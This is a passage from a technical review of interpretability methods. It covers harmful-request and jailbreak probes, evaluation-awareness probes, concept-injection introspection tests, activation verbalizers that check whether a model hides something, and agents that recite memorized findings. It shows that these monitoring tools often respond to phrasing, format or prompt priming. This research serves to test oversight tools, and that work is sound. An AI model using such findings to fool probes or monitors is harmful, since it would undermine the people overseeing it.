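*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but classifiers based on short word sequences mostly exceeded 95% too. The team then replaced the harmful content while keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. When the team paraphrased the requests to remove the phrasing typical of harmful ones, the probes flagged at most about 17%. The training data contained no harmless requests with that typical phrasing, so the probes had no examples that separated phrasing from harm.

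In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). On types of prompt held out of training, probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The probes' lead over the classifier went from 0.15–0.20 there to 0.03–0.20 on a separate set of prompts. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They evidently use more than vocabulary, but they still partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

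Some datasets are too easy for a comparison between a probe and a text-only baseline to be informative. Lee and Kondor found that word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), so a probe could not score much higher, whatever it had learned. A probe that only matches the baseline may still rely on something other than words. It is also hard to compare a text-only baseline fairly with a direction built from separate prompts, as in Noël's study, because the baseline was trained on labels from the test set's distribution and the direction was not.

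### Equal accuracy with different sensitivity

Even a probe that clearly beats the text can mix the target with another concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, begins with two scores,

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN,

where α is between 0 and 1. In the restaurant example with α = 0.8, s₂ is 0 or 0.8 when the service is bad and 1 or 1.8 when it is good. Every good-service review still ranks above every bad-service one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. Yet if someone rewrote only the comments about the food, s₁ would stay the same and s₂ would change by 0.8.

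Klein measured this change with nuisance-only edits, which are rewrites meant to change only N. Sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score after such an edit, divided by the average score gap between the two target classes. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. Crowd workers had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails" to remove a negation. To limit the effect of bad edits, Klein required two language models to accept each one and used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score moves after any small change.

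For each setting and model, Klein trained 70 probes that differed in method, layer and probe settings. The nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training data. The table gives the range of sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
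| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. In the biographies, two probes that identify surgeons equally well can react very differently when "she" becomes "he". The rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings, so choosing the more accurate probe sometimes meant choosing the more sensitive one.

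The two product-review settings help separate the effect of the training data from associations in ordinary text. Negation is more common in negative reviews, while first-person words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative ones. When Klein made each feature equally correlated with sentiment in the training data, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The probes learned to use the first person because of how Klein selected the reviews.

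The exact values are less certain than the pattern. The two judging models often disagreed, and they accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits. Using all the restaurant edits would have given higher sensitivities but a similar ranking of the probes. Two other language models flagged 12 to 22% of the accepted negation edits for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for being broken text.

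### Training without the correlation

If the nuisance agrees with the target in half of the training examples, 2ρ − 1 is zero and the unwanted term disappears from the difference of means. Klein found that balancing the examples this way mostly worked. For the biographies and product reviews, the average sensitivity of the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero. For restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 in Qwen, but individual reviews still showed larger sensitivities, both positive and negative.

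Some sensitivity can remain because the model's own directions for the two concepts overlap. If c is the cosine between u and v, the formula for d gives a sensitivity of

(2ρ − 1 + c) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c).

With uncorrelated training data, this equals c. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83, and it predicted the sensitivity of difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression can find a direction that avoids much of the overlap, which may explain why the most accurate probes did better than the cosine predicted.

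When researchers cannot collect balanced data, they can use nuisance erasure, which estimates the nuisance direction within each target class, removes it from the activations, and then trains the probe. In Qwen, with correlated training data, erasure lowered sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 and to the first person from 0.17 to 0.07, with equivalent accuracy. Sensitivity to food fell from 0.83 to 0.34. Erasure requires labels for the nuisance, so it cannot remove one that researchers have not identified.

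A conflict set, containing only examples where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food, can also help choose between probes. Among standard probes trained on correlated restaurant reviews, selecting by AUROC on the conflict set instead of overall AUROC lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 in Qwen. When erased probes were also available, sensitivity fell to 0.34 and ordinary AUROC dropped by 0.007.

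A conflict set is also an incomplete test. In the two-score example, s₂ is 1 for good service with bad food and 0.8 for the reverse, so its AUROC is still 1. In real scores, noise would cause ranking errors because the gap is smaller. Conversely, a score that tracks only bad food would rank a conflict set perfectly while ignoring the service. For this reason, Klein calls it a stress test rather than a measure of validity.

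In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built a conflict set for evaluation awareness by having a language model rewrite user requests in a benchmark format. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained to separate benchmark questions from user chats classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout. When Devbunova trained a new probe on examples of both classes in both formats, the error fell to 7.2%.

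*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this second probe as having recovered a genuine signal of context, but the probe could instead have learned to recognize the sources of its examples. All the evaluation examples came from four benchmarks, and all the deployment examples came from one collection of chats, some of them rewritten by a language model. The informal evaluation examples were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, and such lines contain little that would indicate to a model that they were part of a test. Evaluating the probe on benchmarks and chats from sources outside its training data would help show which it learned.

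### Which test answers which question

The right test depends on what else might explain the score, and each one has a blind spot.

| Test | Procedure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed framings | Combine several positive prompts with several negative ones around the same task texts | Anything that all the prompts on one side have in common |
| Text-only baseline | Train a simple classifier on the words, with the probe's labels and data split | Text cues that are too subtle for word counts |
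| Permuted-label direction | Randomly flip the labels that define the direction and keep every other step | A real signal that the test items are too poor to reveal |
| Conflict set | Test only on cases where target and nuisance disagree | A score that tracks only the reversed nuisance |
| Nuisance-only edits | Change one attribute in each text and compare with placebo edits | Edits that also change the target or its strength |

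Text-only baselines and permuted-label directions take little effort and, unlike conflict sets and edits, don't require the researcher to name a suspected nuisance. If a probe barely beats either one, the researcher should first look for better test data. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) suggests a related test for concept probes, which compares the original direction with a second one deliberately trained on features that accompany the concept but are not necessary for it.

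Crossed framings matter most for comparisons between models. Researchers should report the score for every combination, because an average hides how much the result depends on wording. A study has not established a trend with model size if the direction of that trend changes between reasonable prompts.

Klein describes the paper's claim as narrower than "probes are invalid" and says that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a score measures a concept. Noël's and Devbunova's results likewise concern the methods and leave open whether models represent being evaluated. Dependence on a nuisance can be harmless for some uses. A restaurant chain could use the mixed service score to sort reviews as long as service and food usually go together. The score would be least reliable where the chain would most need it, at a branch where the cooking stayed good after the service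 declined.

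## Priming: when the question or the text supplies the answer

Prompt wording can change a probe's direction, though the probe returns only a number. In other interpretability methods, a language model writes the result in sentences. For example, a researcher can ask a model about its own internal state, have a second model describe the first one's activations, or let an AI agent run experiments and explain them. The model writing the result can often produce a plausible answer from the question alone or from what it learned in training.

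### Asking a model about an injected thought

Concept injection tests whether a model can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) built a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activation on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one while adding the vector. A trial succeeded if the model answered coherently and claimed to detect a thought before naming the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production Claude models claimed to detect one.

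The trials without injection used the same prompt, so the prompt alone does not produce a "yes". But the prompt and the injection together could. The added vector may disturb the computation in a general way that makes the model less likely to give its usual "no", and the prompt already suggests an explanation. The model can then name the correct word without recognizing the injection, because steering a model toward bread makes it talk about bread.

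To reduce the priming, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without describing the setup. Injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. If both rates come from 50 trials, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so the injection probably had an effect. But about half of the affirmative answers would have occurred without it. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. One, after an injection of "amphitheaters", described "architectural spaces layered within my processing".

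Lindsey infers that the original prompt makes the model better at detecting injections, but the result is equally consistent with the prompt supplying part of the answer. The two success rates are also hard to compare, because the neutral question gives the model little reason to name a concept.

### A document that raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured the effect of priming more directly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added the concept vector only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed it, asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept, and recorded the probability of "yes". With no further information in the prompt, that probability was 0.2% without injection and 0.3% with it. When the prompt included a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states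 and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8% without injection and 39.9% with it.

The document did more than make "yes" generally more likely. It multiplied the odds of a false "yes" by about four, and the same factor would have raised 0.3% to only 1.2%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore describe a latent ability that the right prompt brings out. Logit lens results support this interpretation, showing a strong "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64 that weakened before the output.

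Prompts with false or meaningless text sometimes worked better than a prompt with accurate information. The team tested 24 combinations of question wording and background text, scoring each by the average of the "yes" rate with injection and the "no" rate without it. Guessing gives 50%, and the explanatory document gave 70%. Falsely telling the model that someone had finetuned its weights toward a concept gave 84% with the same document. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% with no document and 84% after meaningless filler text. A poetic text raised the probability of "yes" to 47% without injection, and injection lowered that probability.

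The direction of the effect also depends on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced the score from 75.2% to 37.9%, meaning injection made "yes" about 24 percentage points less likely. A researcher who tested only one prompt could have reported a strong ability, no ability or a reversed effect.

### Control questions that are hard enough

One control asks unrelated questions whose answer is clearly no, to test whether injection makes the model say yes to anything. Lindsey found no increase in yes answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts below 0.2 percentage points on easy factual questions, but up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, answers to those questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Easy factual questions are therefore a weak control, since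 a model that strongly favors the correct answer will still give it when injection disturbs its computation.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026), Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and used control prompts that closely matched the original. Some of these kept the statement that the researcher would intervene on half of the trials but changed the supposed intervention. In 29% of trials with a vector injected at layer 30, Qwen reported having hands that it could feel. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, which it never did without injection. At the layers where they compared these questions, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often, in roughly 30 to 60% of trials.

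At many other layers, the injected model was about as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that affirmative answers at those layers reflect a bias specific to this kind of prompt. In an earlier version of their paper, they took a large gap between the answers to the two questions at some layers as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew this interpretation after noticing that the prompt about the other model was much longer. Equally long prompts about the model itself also produced few reports at the early layers, so length could explain the gap.

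Their other main experiment put the answer in the text by replacing the model's usual reply to the setup, "Ok.", with the concept itself, such as "Bread.", before the question. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8%) and detection by up to 11.4 points. In Llama, identification rose by up to 9.3 points and detection by up to 7.8. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, so the odd word alone was not enough to produce a "yes".

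The text can evidently supply much of the name, while the "yes" depends more on the injection. But the two rates are not independent, because an identification counts only if the model also reports detecting an injection. The wrong guesses are better evidence that the name and the "yes" have different sources, since 74.8% of them were "apple" in Qwen. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers the model mentioned the injected concept much less often. This suggests that the model detects a disturbance without identifying its content and that continued steering often provides the word.

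### A question the prompt cannot answer

A better test requires an answer that the text cannot reveal. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes one. The prompt contains ten labeled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and only its first output token counts. The prompt may make the model more willing to name a position, but the text is identical wherever the injection occurs. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters averaged 44 to 66% correct on injected trials, where guessing among the positions would give 10%.

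When the team injected random directions of the same length, accuracy stayed below chance, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found almost no effect from random noise of matched length. Lindsey did get reports of an injected thought from random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only when their length matched that of a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The comparison in Zou and colleagues somewhat favors concept vectors, because the team chose the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts for high accuracy. A fully matched control would select random directions in the same way.

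These results are good evidence that models can use information about an injection, and priming cannot explain how they locate it correctly. But how often they report an injection overall still depends on the prompt. On trials without injection, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were letters in order, but only 13% when they were shuffled digits. A figure such as 20% or 39.9% therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. There is even less support for the vivid details that often accompany a correct report, which Lindsey warns the model may have invented.

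### Verbalizers that reconstruct the input

A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words or answers questions about them. Suppose the target model, the one under study, has read a sentence about Japan, and the verbalizer reports that the currency is the yen. The target's activations may have contained that fact, or the verbalizer may have recovered the word "Japan" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Recovering the input and answering from it is called text inversion.

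Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two verbalizers. One is a model finetuned to answer questions about activations. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that hasn't been finetuned for the task and lets that model continue the text. On six kinds of factual question with Llama-3.1-8B, the finetuned verbalizer averaged 64% and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given the input text and the question but no activations. With Ministral-8B, this text-only baseline scored higher than both verbalizers.

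The team then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from activations. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstructed text again averaged 64%. This shows that the benchmark cannot distinguish text inversion from reading the target's knowledge, but it doesn't prove that verbalizers work by inversion.

To separate them, Li and colleagues finetuned target models on biographies of fictional people and asked questions about those people. In one version, the facts matched what the names suggested, such as a likely country of origin. A second version shuffled the facts among the people, and a third used invented names and facts. The table gives accuracy averaged over six attributes, such as country and favorite food. The last two rows are for a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute.

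| Facts the target learned | Facts the verbalizer learned | Finetuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the names | None | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | None | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Invented | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented | The same invented facts | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| None | Invented | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The finetuned verbalizer's advantage over the text-only baseline, which averaged only 0.15, nearly vanished once names no longer gave clues to the answers. The first row alone would have made the verbalizer look more successful than it was. It had also learned to answer briefly, which helps when only the first 20 tokens count, so a text-only baseline should have the same training in answer format.

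Both verbalizers did at least as well in the last row, where the target had never learned the facts, as in the row above, where it had. Teaching the target the facts made no visible difference to the answers, which is more informative than the nonzero scores alone. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the last row, but that is too strict, because guessing among ten answers gives about 10%, and Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer.

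The zeros in the third row are harder to interpret because an untrained verbalizer may be unable to produce an invented word even if the activations identify it. The facts may also have been only weakly present in the activations, since a linear probe recovered them 18 to 38% of the time on the larger set.

### Better training and remaining errors

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested verbalizers with more varied training on a similar set of fictional people. The target model read only "My name is" and a name, so reconstructing the input would not reveal the person's favorite food. In the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained verbalizer, which is close to guessing because many answers applied to just three to five of the 100 people. In Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. The verbalizers evidently extracted some knowledge that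 existed only in the target. But they were wrong most of the time and, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, often answered even when their confidence was low.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage text inversion during training. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but answerable from its activations. Together with three other changes, this raised a benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%, but the verbalizers still hallucinate frequently.

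These questions need a separate test of whether they resist text inversion. The verbalizer is a finetuned copy of the target, so it could recover the first part of the reasoning and predict the rest. The text-only baseline should therefore let the original model continue the text before answering. On one task, explaining why the target was about to change course, Bauer and colleagues compared a verbalizer with the original model, which read the full text. The verbalizer scored higher than the original model when it received the last 50 activations, but its score fell from 2.10 to 1.26 out of 5 when it received only one.

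A default answer can also hide information. Some verbalizers tended to output "No" whatever the question. On a flattery detection task, one had an accuracy of 0.50, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits gave an AUROC of 0.83.

Verbalizers also have default words when they give open-ended descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found this problem with "book" and, in a milder form, with "song", so recovery of a hidden word looks better than it is when the secret is one of these. Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling ten answers and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. On a secret-word task, this raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% and kept 19.4% of the cases. Agreement removes random errors, but a word that the verbalizer produces by default could still pass the filter, so it is still necessary to compare unrelated targets.

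### Research agents that already know the paper

Language models explain single latents, and they now also work as agents that choose experiments and interpret the results. Researchers often evaluate such agents by whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. The agent received each circuit's components and had to determine what each one does, using tools such as patching and the logit lens. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

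The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers, but Claude had memorized published findings about the best-known circuit, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the team asked about this circuit without providing any experiments, Claude listed individual attention heads and their published roles. GPT-5 could also recall findings about it. The memorization was easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude did not mention recognizing the task, seldom used the original terms and still made mistakes.

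For another circuit, which tracks what is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one. A system given a fixed set of results, which could not run its own experiments, also performed about as well as the agent, so the score showed no benefit from experimenting.

To check whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly permuted versions. Performance on the best-known circuit fell substantially once the permuted share exceeded 70%, so the agent was not simply reciting the paper. But performance barely changed at lower noise levels, so the agent may still recall the published answer and abandon it only when the experiments clearly contradict it.

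Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete as well. One paper described a head as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. The team therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. One exchange covers the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ), and another covers those that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between two heads is

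distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each exchange moves the next-token probabilities. Each head then gets a silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. A good grouping scores well above 0.

On the five tasks with scores, random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18, the published groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, and the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07. So the test can identify poor groupings without experts. It does not check the descriptions, so a correct group with the wrong explanation would pass. It also cannot detect memorization, because an agent that recited the published grouping would get the same score. Finally, heads that contribute little may look interchangeable because swapping them changes little.

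### Changing the activations while keeping the words

A researcher can measure how much a verbalizer's answers depend on the activations it receives by keeping the question fixed and replacing the activations. If a verbalizer answers "yes" to whether a model is hiding something for 80% of suspect models, but also for 75% of ordinary models, nearly all of its "yes" answers come from the question or the verbalizer's own tendencies.

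The simplest baseline sets the activations to zero, but a verbalizer trained on real activations may respond to zeros with nonsense, which would make the baseline look too weak. Using activations from another real input avoids this problem and shows whether the answer depends on the input. To test whether the answer depends on the target model's knowledge, the activations should come from the same text in a model that never learned the fact. For the fictional biographies, this means running the same names through the model before finetuning. If the verbalizer relies on text inversion, its answer should be the same with activations from before and after finetuning.

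Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the descriptions depend on the activations by doing arithmetic on the activations, for example adding those for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man". At the word's own position, the descriptions named the expected fourth word (in this example, "queen") 80 to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. The descriptions clearly depend on the activations, although the verbalizer's own knowledge of such word pairs may help it reach the answer.

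Facts planted only in the target should be unrelated to the names, and the answers should be ordinary words that the verbalizer can produce. As a positive control, the researcher should also confirm that the target can state the facts and that a probe can find them in the activations. The researcher should question the target in more than one way, because in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments the finetuned models answered open questions about the fictional people with over 80% accuracy but fell to near chance on yes-or-no versions. For a research agent, the equivalent of planted facts is a newly trained model with a known mechanism that no paper describes.

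## Directions, features and best layers that do not reproduce

A direction can classify new examples accurately and still change almost completely when a researcher repeats the study on fresh data. A change in the sampled examples, the estimation method or the random seed can cause this. Choosing the best of many layers or attention heads is another source of instability.

### Two accurate directions that barely agree

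Suppose activations have d = 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1, and the true averages of two classes lie Δ = 5 apart. A researcher splits the data in half, leaving n = 100 examples of each class in each half, and computes a difference of means from each. The result is the true difference plus noise. Averaging 100 examples leaves a variance of 1/100 in each coordinate, and subtracting one average from another doubles it. The noise therefore has a squared length of about 2d/n = 82, compared with 25 for the true difference. It is independent between the halves, so only the true difference adds to their dot product, and their cosine is about

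Δ² / (Δ² + 2d/n) = 25/107 = 0.23.

Each estimated direction has a cosine of √0.23 = 0.48 with the true direction, so the class averages are 0.48 × 5 = 2.4 apart along the estimate. New examples vary along it with a standard deviation of 1, so the AUROC is Φ(2.4/√2) = 0.96, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Although the estimation error is large, it is unrelated to the noise in new examples, so it shrinks the gap between the classes but rarely reverses the ranking of two examples from different classes.

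A split-half cosine of 0.23 should be compared with 1, the value for perfect agreement. In a test against zero, the agreement would look overwhelming, because 0.23 is about 15 times the typical chance value of 1/√4,096. Reaching 0.9 would take about 2,950 examples per class in each half. Computing the direction from both halves together also helps. If the split-half cosine is r, that direction would have a cosine of 2r/(1 + r), here 0.38, with the direction from an equally large repeat of the study.

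This instability distorts comparisons between directions, though it matters little if the direction is only used as a classifier. If "honesty" and "truthfulness" had the same true direction, estimates from separate samples of this size would still have a cosine of only 0.23, which a researcher could mistake for evidence of two distinct concepts. Dividing the observed cosine by the geometric mean of the two split-half cosines corrects for this on average, but the result is unreliable when those split-half cosines are small.

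### A split-half test on 1,036 concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-of-means directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. The table gives the range of medians across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

| Stories per side in each sample | AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between independent estimates |
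|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories, the directions already classified well but agreed poorly, as in the worked example. Each story had the same setup as a story for the opposite concept. The samples in the last two rows kept these pairs together, while those in the first two rows were drawn independently for each concept. At the rate of improvement in the first two rows, 500 unmatched stories would give a cosine of about 0.98. Matching therefore probably reduced the squared length of the noise to about a quarter, because differences between setups cancel.

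The full-size estimates pass the split-half test. A cosine of 0.994 is an angle of about 6 degrees. In Qwen3-8B, different concepts in the tightest family, which covers cooperation and compromise, had an average cosine of 0.76, or about 40 degrees. Sampling noise is small compared with that average separation, though some pairs of concepts may be closer.

Random halves of a dataset share its peculiarities, so a split by writer, topic or source gives a better idea of what would happen in a new study. Two language models had each written half of the stories, and directions computed separately from each writer's stories had a median cosine of about 0.87, or 30 degrees. Each estimate used 500 stories per side, as in the last row of the table, so sample size cannot explain the lower cosine. Directions from one writer still classified the other's stories with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, so accuracy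 again did not reveal the change. Changing the prompt framing can have an even larger effect, as Noël found for evaluation awareness.

A stable direction may also track vocabulary. In the English stories, a classifier that used only words separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. Pairs whose two sides used similar words converged more slowly, and the slowest 5% included truthfulness versus lying and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words and recomputed the directions. Nine of the new directions had a cosine of at least 0.91 with the originals, while "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. Most of these directions evidently do not depend on the replaced words but could still depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

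### Different estimators for probing and steering

Two methods of estimating a concept's direction can disagree even with unlimited data because they estimate different quantities. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means is (1, 0). The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Both directions are correct, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

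Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this tradeoff in a November 2026 study of three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ,

where δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a discriminant, which corrects for correlated noise, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. To make steering comparisons fair, they chose the strength of each direction so that all had the same average effect on the model's predictions for neutral text.

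Probing worked best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

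The ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the criterion also counted cases where the best ranges for probing and steering were the same. It is much less certain whether an intermediate direction beats the difference of means. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on half of the held-out data had a steering effect 27 to 56% larger than the difference of means on the other half. But when the probe and steering texts matched, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

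The direction of a logistic regression probe depends on the regularization strength λ relative to the variance τ, so a low cosine between the probe and a difference of means is weak evidence that two studies found different representations. Researchers should refit both estimators on the same data before comparing them. They should also report λ relative to τ, which was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model. Setting λ = 1 would give a direction close to the difference of means in Llama and close to the discriminant direction in Gemma.

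### What predicts unreliable steering

A steering vector can reproduce almost perfectly even if it suits few individual examples. Suppose each training pair gives one difference between a positive and a negative activation, all of equal length, and any two of them have an average cosine of c. Two independent averages of n differences then have a cosine of about

nc / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With c = 0.05 and n = 100, this is 0.84. More data would raise it further, but the individual differences would still point in very different directions.

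Braun's (2025) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about assistant behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable for datasets where the activation differences between positive and negative training examples had higher cosine similarity to one another, and where the positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering vector. Vectors from seven types of training prompt pointed in different directions but performed similarly, so an unstable direction does not necessarily make steering worse.

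One of Braun's measures of agreement is the cosine between each pair's difference and the final steering vector, which is the average of those differences. Because each difference is part of the average, the cosine is about 1/√n even for n unrelated differences, or 0.1 for 100 pairs. Comparing each difference with the average of the others removes this effect.

Braun attributes poor reliability to behaviors that a single direction cannot approximate. Mislabeled examples, or a dataset that covers several behaviors, could produce the same pattern. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that one vector can mix several behaviors. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on activation differences and found components related to refusal inside a vector meant to make responses unsafe. Removing those components changed the model's behavior in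 a targeted way.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicts steering success from the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first at a given layer. Across 24 controlled concept families, the peak value of this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Steering worked well for continents, where the share reached about 0.70, but had almost no effect for number parity (odd or even), where it stayed below 0.05.

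The lens score also helped choose a layer, correlating with the steering effect at 0.63 to 0.92 within concept families. But both tend to rise with depth, and controlling for depth in Gemma-2-2B reduced a pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51. The middle layer, a common default, had a lens score of zero for all five concept families in that analysis.

Billa measured steerability by the probability of the target token in the next position, which is also where the lens reads. This avoids the scoring mismatch in Nadaf's comparison of lenses and steering, but it makes a close relationship between lens score and steerability less surprising. The result may not carry over to traits such as flattery, which no single token expresses. The lens score also did not predict steerability across five families with different task formats (correlation 0.18, p = 0.54). Billa built the controlled families to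 remove those format differences.

### Sparse autoencoders with different random seeds

A difference of means involves no random seed, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Training a sparse autoencoder, however, can reach many solutions, so two runs on the same activations may produce different dictionaries.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Leask and colleagues (2025) of two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each. For 94% of the latents in one dictionary, the other contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. That threshold is lenient. Suppose one dictionary has separate latents for "dog" and "cat" at right angles, and the other has one latent for their sum and one for their difference. Every latent then has a match with a cosine of 0.71, although neither latent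 in the second dictionary represents a single animal. Several latents can also share one match. A stricter method is to pair the latents one to one and report the whole distribution of cosines.

Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a similar latent reappears in another run. Latents that were likely to reappear carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but as a group they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did reproduce. This fits the dog-and-cat example, where the two dictionaries span the same plane but divide it differently.

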